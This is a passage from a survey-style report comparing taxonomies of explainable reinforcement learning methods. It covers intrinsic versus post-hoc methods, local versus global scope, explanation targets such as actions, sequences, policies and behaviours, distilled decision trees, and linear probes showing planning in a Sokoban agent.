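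The survey's own rules exclude most of these. Every intrinsic method is global, order applies only to post-hoc methods, and the section on agnostic and specific methods adds no new distinction. That leaves 36 combinations:

| Type | Scopes | Formats | Orders | Combinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Post-hoc | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Intrinsic | 1 | 4 | 1 (does not apply) | 4 |
| Combined | 2 | 4 | 1 (does not apply) | 8 |

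The 36 combinations are an upper limit, because some may make little sense. The count also requires each method to have one value for each criterion, which is not true of interestingness analysis. Even so, once readers know that a method is intrinsic, they can learn only its format from the other four criteria.

Using "agnostic" and "specific" in their ordinary senses would raise the total to 60 combinations. Post-hoc methods could be either, which doubles their 24 combinations to 48, while intrinsic and combined methods would always be specific because they depend on a particular model design. Søgaard objects that analysis before training doesn't refer to a model at all, so the other criteria cannot apply to it. Leaving it out would remove 16 of the 60.

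Some of these dependencies follow from the definitions. Søgaard notes that every model-agnostic method must be post-hoc, since an intrinsic method must be compatible with the architecture it trains with. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) likewise classifies all intrinsic methods as model-specific.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes the same three distinctions as independent axes. They are not fully independent, because no method can be both intrinsic and model-agnostic, which leaves only six of the eight combinations possible. The paper adds that most methods in its field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. That clustering is compatible with independence, because a rare combination may just be one that few people have tried.

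Alharin and colleagues' rule that every intrinsic method is global is only a choice, and probably a poor one. They argue that a readable replacement stands in for the whole model rather than a subset of its decisions. That is true, but scope is supposed to concern what somebody can explain with the replacement. Speith observes that a person could trace one classification through a decision tree too large to comprehend as a whole. VIPER's half-cheetah tree is one such tree, yet the rule makes it global.

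In *Methods Overview*, Molnar separates models by whether people can understand the whole model, its parts, or its individual predictions. He imagines an image classifier that finds the pictures in its memory most similar to a new one and returns their most common label. Showing those pictures fully explains one prediction, but nobody could understand the whole memory. This would be an intrinsic method with local explanations, like the one in Puiutta and Veith's grid.

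*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) and *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on explaining classifiers, avoid the issue by dividing only post-hoc methods by scope. Molnar's current edition goes further and arranges the criteria as a tree. Methods are intrinsic or post-hoc, post-hoc methods are model-agnostic or model-specific, and only model-agnostic methods are local or global. The tree has no impossible combinations, but it can't classify a gradient-based heatmap as local, even though the heatmap explains a single decision, because the method is model-specific. Speith criticises some earlier classifications for similarly excluding local explanations from model-specific methods.

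The meaning of "post-hoc" can change with a method's scope. Søgaard argues that a local post-hoc method comes after a particular prediction, while a global one comes after training, so he considers classifications that combine timing and scope inconsistent. This is less of a problem if "post-hoc" means that the method does not change the policy. A heatmap made after one lane change and a set of clips made after training both meet that definition.

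### Saliency maps as local or global

Alharin and colleagues introduce saliency maps as either local or global. A local map explains a model's decision about one image, while a global map shows which pixels matter for a chosen class across the whole model. For the invented car, a global map would be one picture of what generally makes the network favour steering left. But when they sort methods by scope, they classify saliency maps as local and don't mention global ones.

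Saliency maps can reasonably be classed as local, because those described for reinforcement learning mostly concern single frames. Wang and colleagues, for example, made separate maps for the two parts of a network that played a driving game. The part that estimated how good a state was responded to the road, while the part that compared actions responded to other cars only when there was a collision to avoid. But Wang and colleagues used these maps to learn what the two parts do in general, so local maps can support a global conclusion if someone looks at enough of them.

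Several other methods fit their categories poorly. Alharin and colleagues write that abstracted policy graphs aim to explain local decisions, but classify them as global because the graph represents the policy. They describe RS-Rainbow, which marks important regions of the screen, as having built-in interpretation, but classify it as post-hoc. They also put perturbation maps under "after training", although Greydanus and colleagues had used them to watch agents learn.

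These cases suggest that the survey often classifies a whole family of methods by criteria that apply to a particular version, output or use. For example, "saliency maps" is too broad a category for a single label, while a heatmap of one frame from a trained agent is easy to classify.

### Criteria for methods, outputs and quality

Of the six criteria, explanation type and model-agnosticism describe the method, order describes when someone uses it, and scope and format describe its output. Fidelity measures how closely that output matches the policy, whereas accuracy measures the quality of the policy itself.

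Søgaard argues that a classification of methods should not include the form of the output, because LIME alone can produce rules, coefficients, visualisations and more. Speith includes it because it affects who can use the explanation. Both are right, because a researcher developing a method can leave the format open, but a passenger has to be able to read the particular explanation they receive.

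Treating scope as a property of the output also resolves the problem with intrinsic methods. The whole VIPER tree can be global and one path through it local, so VIPER doesn't need a single scope.

The next table classifies the four example methods by all six criteria, using "agnostic" and "specific" in the ordinary sense. Alharin and colleagues do not review reward decomposition, so this report applied their definitions to fill in its column. Fidelity and accuracy are matters of degree, so the last row lists what can be graded for each method.

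| Criterion | VIPER | HIGHLIGHTS | Perturbation saliency | Reward decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation type | Intrinsic if the tree drives; post-hoc if the network does | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Combined |
| Scope | Global for the tree; local for one path | Global for the set of clips | Local for one heatmap | Local for one bar chart |
| Format | Rules | List of states and actions, shown as video | Image | Image containing numbers |
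| Order | After the network's training | After training | During or after training | Set up before training; charts available during or after |
| Agnostic or specific | Works with any network that supplies Q-values or action probabilities | Works with any agent that supplies Q-values | Works with any policy that takes images and outputs numbers | Specific to agents that learn a Q-value for each reward type |
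| Fidelity and accuracy | How well the tree drives, or how closely it matches the network | Whether the chosen clips represent the agent's behaviour | Whether bright areas are the ones that affect the agent | Whether each bar forecasts its type of reward correctly |

Reward decomposition is the hardest method to classify. It counts as combined in this scheme because the agent is still a neural network but has to learn different outputs. Puiutta and Veith call it post-hoc and global, while Septon and colleagues call it intrinsic. The combined type is useful here because an engineer can see from it that the method requires changing the agent but doesn't make the whole policy readable. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* has a similar middle category for methods that adapt the learning algorithm, and puts reward-based explanations there.

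VIPER and reward decomposition also show that the order of application is a poor guide to how much extra training a method needs. An engineer who has already trained a network can still run VIPER, but cannot get reliable bars for each type of reward without further training. Explanation type is a better guide than order to whether a method needs a new agent.

### The labels in use in 2026

According to *TREX*, a commonly used taxonomy for reinforcement learning divides methods into intrinsic and post-hoc, and then into global and local. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) also uses intrinsic and post-hoc as its two broad categories. Its intrinsic category includes models with a part that generates explanations, so the combined type falls within it.

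*SPOTting the Future* (2026) groups methods by whether they explain through features, states, training data or models. It still uses the older labels, describing the first two groups as often useful for "local, post-hoc interpretation".

Some classifications differ only in terminology. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) divides the field into post-hoc explanation and "structural explainability", which covers policies built as graphs and policies that pass through intermediate variables whose meaning people can recognise. Some authors would class policies with such variables as intrinsic, while Alharin and colleagues would class them as combined because the rest of the policy may still be a network that nobody can read.

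## Classifying methods by what they explain

Suppose the invented car moves left to pass the van and, a minute later, is stuck behind a slow lorry in the left lane. A passenger who asks why the car is so slow needs to hear about the earlier lane change. An engineer may also want to know what the agent learned to value from the reward, or which training experiences made it favour the left lane. Neither of them can tell from labels such as "post-hoc" and "local" which methods could help. Since 2021, several surveys have therefore sorted methods by target, meaning what an explanation is about: one action, a sequence of actions, the whole policy, the reward or the training.

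### What labels made for classifiers leave out

A classifier deals with each input separately, and the label it gives one photo has no effect on which photo comes next. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, argue that agents need different explanations because their states are linked. An agent is in its present state partly because of its last action, so an early choice can explain a late result. (Only partly, because wheels slip and other drivers act too.)

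A classifier's aim is obviously to give the right answer, but people around an agent that pursues a reward may not know what earns that reward. Dazeley and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to tidy a room efficiently without damaging anything delicate. Someone who sees it take the long way round a table can't tell which objective caused the detour. Some agents also switch between sub-goals as they work.

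Training also differs, because most classifiers learn from examples collected in advance, whereas an agent's policy affects what experience it collects. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes how this limits a method that traces an agent's choices back to individual training records. The method measures how a record affected the current update to the policy, but not whether that update led the agent to collect better data later.

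The usual classifications fit many reinforcement learning methods because, as Milani and colleagues point out, many of these methods treat a policy as a classifier. Even reward decomposition has a place in Puiutta and Veith's grid. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) therefore go too far when they conclude in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that these classifications are inappropriate for reinforcement learning and can't cover all its methods. The borrowed labels are usually true of a method, but they leave out what many people most need to know about it.

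### Sorting by parts of the learning process

Glanois and colleagues classify methods by whether they make an agent's inputs, its transition model (which predicts how the environment will change after each action) or its decision-making interpretable. Their concern with safety is a good reason to include the inputs, because a readable rule is of little use to an inspector who can't understand the inputs it refers to.

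A decision tree that tested the brightness of single pixels would have this problem. Saulières describes how Sieusahai and Guzdial avoided it by training their tree on a list of the characters and objects on a game screen and their positions. For transition models, the same survey describes an agent by Goel and colleagues that learns how objects move in Atari games. Users can see the outlines of the objects it has detected.

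Milani and colleagues sort 49 papers into three groups according to the part of the agent they explain:

- Feature importance covers the features of the current state that affect an action. Greydanus and colleagues' heatmaps are an example.
- "Learning process and MDP" covers the past experiences, or the parts of the Markov decision process, that led to the agent's behaviour. Cruz and colleagues' agent remembers earlier attempts at its task, so it can report that one action has an 85% chance of success and another only 38%.
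- Policy-level explanations describe long-term behaviour, as a set of HIGHLIGHTS clips does.

They chose these groups because each tells people something different. Feature importance lets a user ask about a single decision, while policy-level explanations help people judge whether the agent is competent overall. The middle group can help engineers improve training. For instance, Gottesman and colleagues look for training records whose removal would greatly change the agent's Q-values, which can show what kind of data is missing.

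Qing and colleagues reason that explaining the whole process at once is too difficult, so each method explains a part of it, and the parts can serve as categories. They use four:

- Agent model: how the agent makes decisions. An example is a policy written as a program.
- Reward: which factors in the reward influence the agent. Besides reward decomposition, this includes methods that design a more understandable reward, such as one that gives credit for following human instructions.
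- State: which past, present or predicted states matter. Yau and colleagues' agent, for example, learns a map of where it expects to go after each action.
- Task: how the agent divides a task into subtasks. In a system by Jiang and colleagues, a high-level agent gives low-level agents instructions in ordinary language.

Qing and colleagues also suggest who might use each kind. For example, task explanations suit people who are new to a task, while reward explanations can help researchers design better rewards. They base these suggestions on their reading of the papers, not on tests with users.

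*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) also sorts methods into four levels: feature, state, dataset and model. Feature-level methods include heatmaps, and model-level methods include readable policies such as decision trees.

The state level covers methods that find the critical moments in a run. One method, StateMask, trains a second network to make the agent act at random at certain moments while changing the final reward as little as possible. A moment is unimportant if acting at random does little harm, and critical otherwise.

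Dataset-level methods identify which training examples shaped the policy. They include influence functions, which estimate how removing one example or giving it more weight would change a model. Cheng and colleagues report that these have worked poorly on large language models, perhaps because the estimates are too rough, or because a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily change what it does. A separate category for training data makes this problem easy to find. Qing and colleagues instead put work on influential past experience in the state category.

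### When one method has two targets

Qing and colleagues object that Milani and colleagues' categories overlap. Milani and colleagues put policies written as programs under feature importance, but a program also shows the agent's long-term behaviour, which belongs at the policy level. They put summaries of behaviour at the policy level, but some of these summaries also identify important training experiences, which belong under the learning process.

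The objection about programs is sound. A readable policy, viewed as a classifier, shows which features lead to which action, but anyone who can read it can also follow it over many steps. When Rachum and colleagues combined the targets from three surveys into one list, they had to split feature importance into interpretable policies and direct explanations of actions.

The objection about summaries is weaker, because Milani and colleagues had already explained how they distinguish the two categories. They put a method at the policy level if it uses whole runs to describe long-term behaviour, and under the learning process if it identifies individual training records.

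Qing and colleagues try to avoid overlap by assigning each method to a single category, based on its primary objective and how it works. But they list Liu and colleagues' linear model U-tree, which also has two places in Puiutta and Veith's grid, under both "agent model" and "state". The double entry is reasonable because the method produces two kinds of explanation. Classifying each explanation separately would avoid the overlap.

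Qing and colleagues discuss another agent under both reward and task, and this double entry is harder to resolve. Lyu and colleagues built the agent with a planner that arranges subtasks and a controller that carries them out. The agent earns an internal reward for its progress on the subtasks, and the planner arranges them to maximise that reward. The internal reward depends on how the agent has divided the task, so explaining either one largely explains the other.

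Assigning each method one primary target therefore doesn't make the categories distinct. Milani and colleagues could adopt the same rule and put each method in one category, but their categories would still overlap. The rule makes papers easier to count, but it can hide part of what a method does. For example, *CausalXRL* (2026) presents a method that produces both a graph of causes and effects for the agent's overall strategy and smaller models of particular situations, which people can use to ask what would have happened otherwise. If we classified the method by one of these, people looking for the other might miss it.

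Some of the confusion comes from the word "explain". Following the philosopher Carl Hempel, Rachum and colleagues distinguish the target of an explanation, which is the thing being explained, from its source, which is the information that explains it. In the bar chart for the lane change, the target is the action and the source is the reward. Qing and colleagues call reward decomposition a "reward-explaining" method, even though the reward is what explains the action.

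Most of Cheng and colleagues' levels are also sources of information for an explanation. A heatmap explains an action by highlighting features, and an influence function explains a policy by identifying training data. One survey may therefore sort methods by the question they answer and another by the information they use to answer it, even though both describe this as sorting by what the methods explain.

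### Categories taken from how people explain behaviour

Dazeley and colleagues took their categories from psychology. Böhm and Pfister had studied the explanations people give for behaviour and arranged them in a network of causes. In this network, an outcome results from either an intentional action or an uncontrolled event. A goal leads to the action, and a temporary state, such as hunger or anger, can lead to the goal. The state may come from the person's lasting disposition or from the situation. For example, a student who barely passed an exam might say that the exam was too hard, which upset her, so she aimed only to pass.

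Dazeley and colleagues adapted the network to agents and renamed some of its parts. The table applies their seven categories to the invented car.

| Category | Meaning | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the agent detects or infers | A van is 20 metres ahead |
| Expectation | What others expect of the agent | Other drivers expect it to leave a safe gap |
| Disposition | A temporary internal priority | The gap has fallen below a threshold, so safety comes first |
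| Goal | What the agent is currently pursuing | Get past the van |
| Action | What it does | Steer left |
| Event | Something it doesn't control | The wheels slip on a wet patch |
| Outcome | What happens in the end | The car passes the van, but more slowly than usual |

An explanation doesn't have to include every step in the causal path. People often give only some of the steps and let the listener fill in the rest, and an agent could do the same. For example, "I steered left to get past the van" includes only the action and the goal.

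Dazeley and colleagues acknowledge that this framework goes beyond most current research. A typical agent has one fixed goal and no changing priorities, so they reviewed existing methods using a simpler version with only perception, action and outcome. One can ask five questions about perception alone: what the agent perceived, how that led to its action, why it didn't lead to a different action, what would have had to change for the agent to act differently, and how the perception affected the outcome.

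The full framework may also fit people better than it fits agents. Its links are the ones people usually mention, and Dazeley and colleagues note that they don't necessarily give the full sequence of causes. A network that steers a car may contain nothing that corresponds to a disposition. A system that filled in that category anyway would produce a rationale, like the Frogger agent's.

Vouros's survey of explainable deep reinforcement learning also treats goals separately, although later authors summarise its categories differently. Qing and colleagues describe them as the agent's preferences and the influence of its goals, while Rachum and colleagues list outcomes, policies and objectives. Rachum and colleagues count only three papers about objectives, including one in which Bica and colleagues infer what an expert is trying to achieve from the expert's preferences among possible outcomes.

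Bekkemoen (2024), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, examined ten earlier reviews and 189 studies, and linked methods to the questions that users and other stakeholders ask. This is useful because people usually know what they want to ask before they know whether the answer lies in the reward, state or policy.

A question can be too vague to show what needs explaining. If a passenger asks "Why are we going so slowly?", they could mean how fast the car is going now, the lane change a minute ago, or the car's tendency to get stuck in the left lane. Someone has to find out which the passenger means before choosing a method.

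### Separating what a method explains from how

Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain and then by how they explain it. A method can explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a particular action. Each of these targets has its own list of ways to explain it.

Decision trees and HIGHLIGHTS clips both explain a policy, but in different ways. Other methods explain a single action, for example by showing a counterfactual state. When Ms. Pac-Man moves right, the method by Huber, Demmler and colleagues generates a similar frame in which the agent would have moved left. Saulières notes that an earlier method's frame for the same move was less convincing because Ms. Pac-Man was missing from it.

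Methods that explain sequences of actions can answer questions like the passenger's. In a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl, the user proposes a different action, and the system works out what would have happened if the agent had taken it and then followed its usual policy. It compares this sequence with the original one by their rewards and by how much each type of reward influenced them. For the invented car, the comparison might show that staying behind the van would have been slower at first but avoided the lorry. Another method, EDGE, learns to predict a run's final reward and marks the moments that mattered most, such as those that led to a defeat in Pong.

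Saulières treats "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" as answers to the second question. A readable tree that an agent learns directly and a tree that imitates a network both explain the policy, and differ only in how they do so. In 54 of the 88 works on interpretable policies, the agent learns a readable policy directly, while the other 34 use a surrogate. The distinction also applies to the environment. Designers can define states and rewards in a readable form from the start, which is intrinsic, or translate unreadable ones later, which is post-hoc.

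"Model-agnostic" and "model-specific" also describe how a method works. "Local" and "global" are hardly needed, because an explanation of an action is local and an explanation of a policy is global. Explanations of sequences fall between the two, which improves on having only two scopes.

This solves a practical problem with the borrowed labels without discarding them. An engineer can choose a target first and then compare the ways of explaining it, including whether each requires a new policy. The survey also shows how many works there are for each combination:

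| Target | Way of explaining it | Works |
|---|---|---:|
| Policy (176) | Interpretable policies | 88 |
| | Readable environments | 49 |
| | Policy summaries | 29 |
| | Visual analysis | 10 |
| Sequence (13) | Counterfactual sequences | 6 |
| | Important elements | 4 |
| | Readable environments | 3 |
| Action (90) | Feature importance | 54 |
| | Expected outcomes, alone or with feature importance | 36 |

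The total is 279 because Saulières lists some works under two targets. For example, Beechey and colleagues' method for measuring feature importance appears under both policy and action. But Saulières counts readable policies only as explanations of a policy, even though they also explain individual actions, on the grounds that the readable policy is the main result and the explanation of an action follows from it. This rule is sensible, but it is another choice about what is primary, and it widens the gap between the counts for policies and actions.

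### Why so few methods explain sequences

Policy-level works make up 63% of the total, action-level works 32% and sequence-level works less than 5%. Saulières suggests that research on classifiers influenced this split, because most methods there explain either one decision or the whole model. Researchers who adapt such a method to an agent get an explanation of an action or a policy, since a classifier has nothing that corresponds to a sequence.

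This is plausible, but Saulières presents it as an assumption, and the counts can't establish it. Another possible cause is that researchers need a simulator or a good model of the environment to work out what would have happened after a different action, whereas they can make a heatmap from a single frame.

Saulières's counting method also makes the imbalance larger. The policy-level total includes 49 works on readable environments, while Milani and colleagues exclude papers that explain only the environment. It also includes 12 works on hierarchical policies or decision trees that were not mainly about making agents understandable. Without these two groups, 115 policy-level works and ten sequence-level works remain, so the counting method accounts for only part of the imbalance.

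Many more methods would count as sequences if a survey sorted them by format. HIGHLIGHTS is one of 13 policy-level works that show people sequences of states and actions, and five action-level works show sequences that might follow an action. But the passenger could not tell from a clip of the car getting stuck behind the lorry which earlier choice was responsible.

These counts only include papers up to 2024. Rachum and colleagues' combined list is similar, with 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions and 11 on trajectories, their word for sequences. An earlier version of Saulières's survey was one of their three sources, so their list isn't independent confirmation.

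Their list also includes the agent's objectives (three papers) and its learning (17 papers) as targets. Saulières has no separate target for either. For example, work by Dao and colleagues on the states that most affected an agent's training appears among the policy summaries. An engineer who wanted to know how training had produced a fault might not think to look there.

### Behaviour as a target

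Rachum and colleagues argue that these five targets leave out behaviours, which are patterns of actions that recur across many runs and which people often want explained. They imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of requests. No single choice of the song is wrong, so an explanation of one action would miss the problem. An explanation of the whole policy would also cover everything the recommender does well.

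They list four properties of a behaviour. It consists of actions, recurs in different runs, can be stronger or weaker, and is limited to certain situations or kinds of action. They then define a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a number to a policy, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, they suggest

m(π) = average of [1 − π(slower | o)] over observations o in which another vehicle is close ahead.

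π(slower | o) is the probability that the policy slows down given observation o. Suppose the invented car's engineers choose three such observations, for which the policy slows down with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The tailgating score is the average probability of not slowing down, which is the average of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.5. The question "Why does the car tailgate?" then becomes "Why is this score so high?"

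The score depends only on the probabilities of actions in observations chosen beforehand, so it can be calculated without running the agent again. For a neural network, it is also possible to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the score. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could use this. One would find the training records that raised or lowered the score, another would measure how much each input feature contributed to it, and the third would look for the smallest change to the policy that brought the score down to a chosen level.

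They have not built any of these versions, so the benefit is still hypothetical, but they do demonstrate the measurement. They trained an agent on a simulated highway, where it lost 1 point for a collision and could earn up to 0.4 points per step for speed and 0.1 for staying in the right-hand lane. They then used six hand-picked observations to score how likely the agent was to take an action that would lead to a crash.

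The agent first learned to drive slowly and keep to the right. After about 4 million training steps, it began to speed up and collided more often. Rachum and colleagues explain that the agent gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost in collisions. They didn't need any of the three methods to explain this, so the example shows how to specify a target for explanation but not that the methods would explain it.

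Choosing the observations can be difficult. Suppose engineers measure overtaking by the probability that the car steers left when the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away. One policy usually steers left at that distance and scores 0.9. Another waits until the gap is 10 metres and scores 0.1, although it overtakes just as often. A policy may also behave strangely in observations it never reaches in practice, and a measure that included them would give a misleading score. Overtaking involves several actions at different times, so a good measure would have to combine them.

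Earlier methods had come close to treating a behaviour as something to explain. Hayes and Shah's system answers questions like "When do you turn left?" It gives the conditions for a pattern, but it doesn't give the reasons for the pattern or measure how strong it is. ASQ-IT, a later system by Amitai and colleagues, plays clips that match a situation the user describes, such as starting behind another car and ending up in a different lane.

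Adding "behaviour" as a sixth target wouldn't neatly complete the list, because Rachum and colleagues' formal definition is broader than their four properties. The probability of steering left in one state and the policy's expected total reward are both behaviour measures. Any pattern that somebody might ask about, from one action to everything the agent does, is a possible target. A survey can group these targets under a few headings, but a paper about a particular method should name the pattern the method explains and the situations in which it looks for that pattern.

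## Whether different schemes classify the same method alike

Surveys that sort methods by different criteria will naturally put the same method in different categories. Disagreement is more worrying when two surveys use the same labels. Two surveys from 2020, one by Puiutta and Veith and one by Alharin and colleagues, both divide methods into intrinsic and post-hoc and into local and global, so a reader would expect them to classify the same method alike.

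### Nine methods in two surveys

Puiutta and Veith's table contains 15 methods, although their text mentions 13. Alharin and colleagues review nine of the same methods. This report's table compares both reviews' classifications with the more recent one by Saulières, who separates policies that an agent learns directly in a readable form from surrogates that imitate another policy.

| Method | Puiutta and Veith | Alharin and colleagues | Saulières |
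|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues' programs | Intrinsic, global | Intrinsic, global | Policy, surrogate |
| Zahavy and colleagues' maps of network activity | Post-hoc, global | Post-hoc, global | Policy, visual analysis; also action, feature importance |
| Hein and colleagues' evolved formulas | Post-hoc, global | Intrinsic, global | Policy, learned directly |
| Shu and colleagues' hierarchical policies | Intrinsic, local | Intrinsic, global | Policy, learned directly |
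| Coppens and colleagues' soft decision trees | Post-hoc, global and local | Intrinsic, global | Policy, surrogate |
| Liu and colleagues' linear model U-trees | Post-hoc, global and local | Intrinsic, global | Policy, surrogate |
| Sequeira and Gervasio's interestingness elements | Post-hoc, local | Post-hoc, global | Policy, summary |
| Hayes and Shah's answers to questions | Post-hoc, global | Post-hoc, local | Policy, readable environment |
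| Van der Waa and colleagues' expected consequences | Post-hoc, global and local | Post-hoc, local | Sequence, counterfactual |

The two 2020 surveys give identical labels to only two of the nine methods, the programs and the maps of network activity. They agree on whether six of the methods are intrinsic or post-hoc and disagree on the other three. They agree on the scope of three methods, contradict each other on three, and partly agree on the remaining three, which Puiutta and Veith call both global and local.

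The two surveys agree on six of the nine methods, which is only modestly better than chance. Puiutta and Veith call seven of the methods post-hoc, and Alharin and colleagues call four post-hoc. If each survey had assigned the same number of post-hoc labels at random, they would have agreed on about four methods on average, because (7 × 4 + 2 × 5) / 9 ≈ 4.2.

Nine methods are far too few to estimate how often surveys disagree in general. They aren't a random sample either, because they are the methods that both teams found by searching Google Scholar and following up references. A different decision about one method would change any of these proportions by 11 percentage points.

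The number nine is debatable, because both surveys also discuss work by Madumal and colleagues on causal explanations. Puiutta and Veith call this work post-hoc and local. Alharin and colleagues classify a follow-up paper that added a tree, and they put it among the decision trees, which makes it intrinsic and global. Counting the work as a tenth method would add a disagreement on both criteria, though both classifications may be right for the paper each survey covers.

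### Why the placements differ

Some conflicts come from different definitions. Alharin and colleagues have to call Shu and colleagues' Minecraft agent global because of their rule about intrinsic methods. Puiutta and Veith, who have no such rule, call it local. They don't say why, but an observer reads the agent's behaviour one step at a time, so either label is defensible.

In other cases, the surveys classified different things. Puiutta and Veith seem to have classified the single interestingness element, which is fairly local because it picks out something specific, such as a situation in which the agent acted unexpectedly. Alharin and colleagues and Saulières seem to have classified the whole collection of elements, which is global because it gives an impression of what the agent can and can't do.

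The surveys are more evenly divided on Hayes and Shah's system, which answers questions about when the agent takes a certain action, what it does under certain conditions, and why it didn't take a certain action. Puiutta and Veith treat the system as explaining the policy, as does Saulières. Alharin and colleagues treat it as explaining single decisions, as do Milani and colleagues, who put it under feature importance. The system can do both, since "When do you turn left?" is about the policy in general, but "Why didn't you turn left?" may be about a single moment.

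Dot-to-Dot, which only the other three surveys cover, is similar. It trains a robot arm to reach a point through intermediate points, with one agent choosing those points and another moving the arm. Alharin and colleagues class its policy as intrinsic and global, and Saulières puts it among readable policies. Milani and colleagues instead classify the method by the heatmap it can also produce, which shows the Q-values for each subtask over the environment, so they put it next to reward decomposition.

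The method by van der Waa and colleagues is a borderline case because it covers more than one decision but much less than the whole policy. When a user asks why the agent did one thing instead of another, the method constructs a second policy that does what the user suggested. It then compares the likely consequences of the two policies in terms such as "near the monster". Of two surveys that have only local and global scopes, one classifies the method as local and the other as both local and global. Saulières avoids this choice by having a category for sequences.

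Differences in definition don't easily explain the disagreement over Hein and colleagues' formulas. Their method uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a policy from records of states, actions and rewards. Puiutta and Veith call it post-hoc, but the other three surveys treat it as a readable policy that the agent learns directly. An earlier method by the same group also learns a policy from data, but writes it as fuzzy rules, and Puiutta and Veith call that one intrinsic. They may have had a reason for classifying the two differently, but it looks more like a mistake.

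Surveys can also agree partly by luck. Zahavy and colleagues compressed the internal activity of an Atari-playing network into a two-dimensional map, in which states that the network represents similarly lie close together. Both 2020 surveys call this method global. Zahavy and colleagues also made heatmaps of individual frames, so Milani and colleagues and Saulières each list the paper a second time, under saliency maps. If either 2020 survey had focused on the heatmaps, the two would have disagreed.

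### Whether a distilled tree explains the network or replaces it

The hardest conflicts between the schemes concern distillation, which trains a simple model to copy a complex one. They affect soft decision trees, linear model U-trees, Verma and colleagues' programs and VIPER. Alharin and colleagues call VIPER intrinsic, Milani and colleagues put it under feature importance, and Saulières calls it a policy-level surrogate. Puiutta and Veith don't include it.

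The labels "feature importance" and "policy" are compatible, because a readable tree explains both single actions and the whole policy. It is harder to say whether the tree is intrinsic, because the surveys use different criteria. Alharin and colleagues classify by form, and count every method that produces a tree as intrinsic because trees are readable. Milani and colleagues and Saulières classify by origin, and separate trees copied from a network from trees that an agent learned directly. Milani and colleagues still use both labels for the copies, describing them as intrinsically interpretable policies obtained by "post-hoc conversion". Puiutta and Veith define the categories by timing, but their placements fit each method's intended use better.

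The tree's form and origin are fixed, but its use can change. Suppose engineers distil the invented car's network into a tree that copies it imperfectly. In fog with a van ahead, the network would go straight but the tree would steer left. If the network controls the car, the car goes straight, and an engineer who consults the tree gets a false account of what the car does. If the tree controls the car, the car steers left, and the path through the tree is exactly the rule it followed, whatever the network would have done.

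The manufacturer could even replace the network with the tree in one model of car, and leave the network driving another model while using the same tree to explain it. The tree's role depends on which of the two policies is deployed, so nobody could determine it by studying the tree or the algorithm that produced it.

Alharin and colleagues hold that a replacement needn't match the original network, but whether this is true also depends on which of the two is deployed. It is true of VIPER, because Bastani and colleagues intended the tree to be deployed. It doesn't fit the soft decision trees of Coppens and colleagues, who wanted them to help people interpret a network that played a Mario game. Alharin and colleagues compare tree methods by whether their designers originally meant them to replace a model or only to explain it, but they don't use this distinction to classify the methods.

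Milani and colleagues make the opposite assumption. They warn that even when a distilled policy performs well and imitates the network closely, the explanation is still the approximate model, not the original policy. This is a good warning if the network is deployed, but if the tree is deployed instead, the tree is the policy that people want to understand.

The two uses can also call for different trees. Puiutta and Veith report that Liu and colleagues tested their U-trees in three environments for fidelity and for how well they played. An older kind of tree, called M5, had slightly higher fidelity in two of the environments, but the U-trees played best overall. This is probably because the M5 trees gave equal weight to everything in the training records, including the network's poor early moves, while the U-trees matched the network better in the states that matter for the score. Someone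 might therefore choose an M5 tree to explain the network but a U-tree to replace it.

If Alharin and colleagues had classified methods by how they are used, they would have called soft decision trees and U-trees post-hoc, since both papers present the trees as ways to interpret a network. They would then have agreed with Puiutta and Veith on whether eight of the nine methods are intrinsic or post-hoc, and disagreed only on Hein and colleagues' formulas.

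Classifying methods by which policy is deployed is also difficult, because many research policies never leave the simulator. A survey often has to go by what the designers intended, and some designers don't say. Some engineers may also want to understand a network that is no longer in use, perhaps to find out why the tree trained to imitate it has a strange rule. If the tree steers left in certain states because the network did, the network is part of the explanation for that rule. A reader then needs to know which policy the question is about, which will usually be the deployed one.

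"Intrinsic" would be the wrong label for a tree that few people could follow, even if it had been deployed in place of the network, because a large tree can be opaque, as Lipton points out. In a soft decision tree, each test multiplies every feature of the state by a weight and gives a probability of branching right. Coppens and colleagues used trees of up to seven levels, and seven levels of tests can contain 127 such sets of weights. Liu and colleagues' trees had hundreds to thousands of nodes, according to Alharin and colleagues.

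### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

Methods for examining a network's internals are a good test of these schemes because the surveys contain few of them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent was model-free, so it had no explicit model of how the board would change. Even so, it behaved as if it planned ahead, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

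Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it really was planning. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict two things from those numbers: the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The probe for a square calculates a score for each answer k,

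score(k) = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe has learned. The probes did much better than similar probes that saw only the board, which suggests that the network had already worked out the answers.

The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked path. The predictions also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving.

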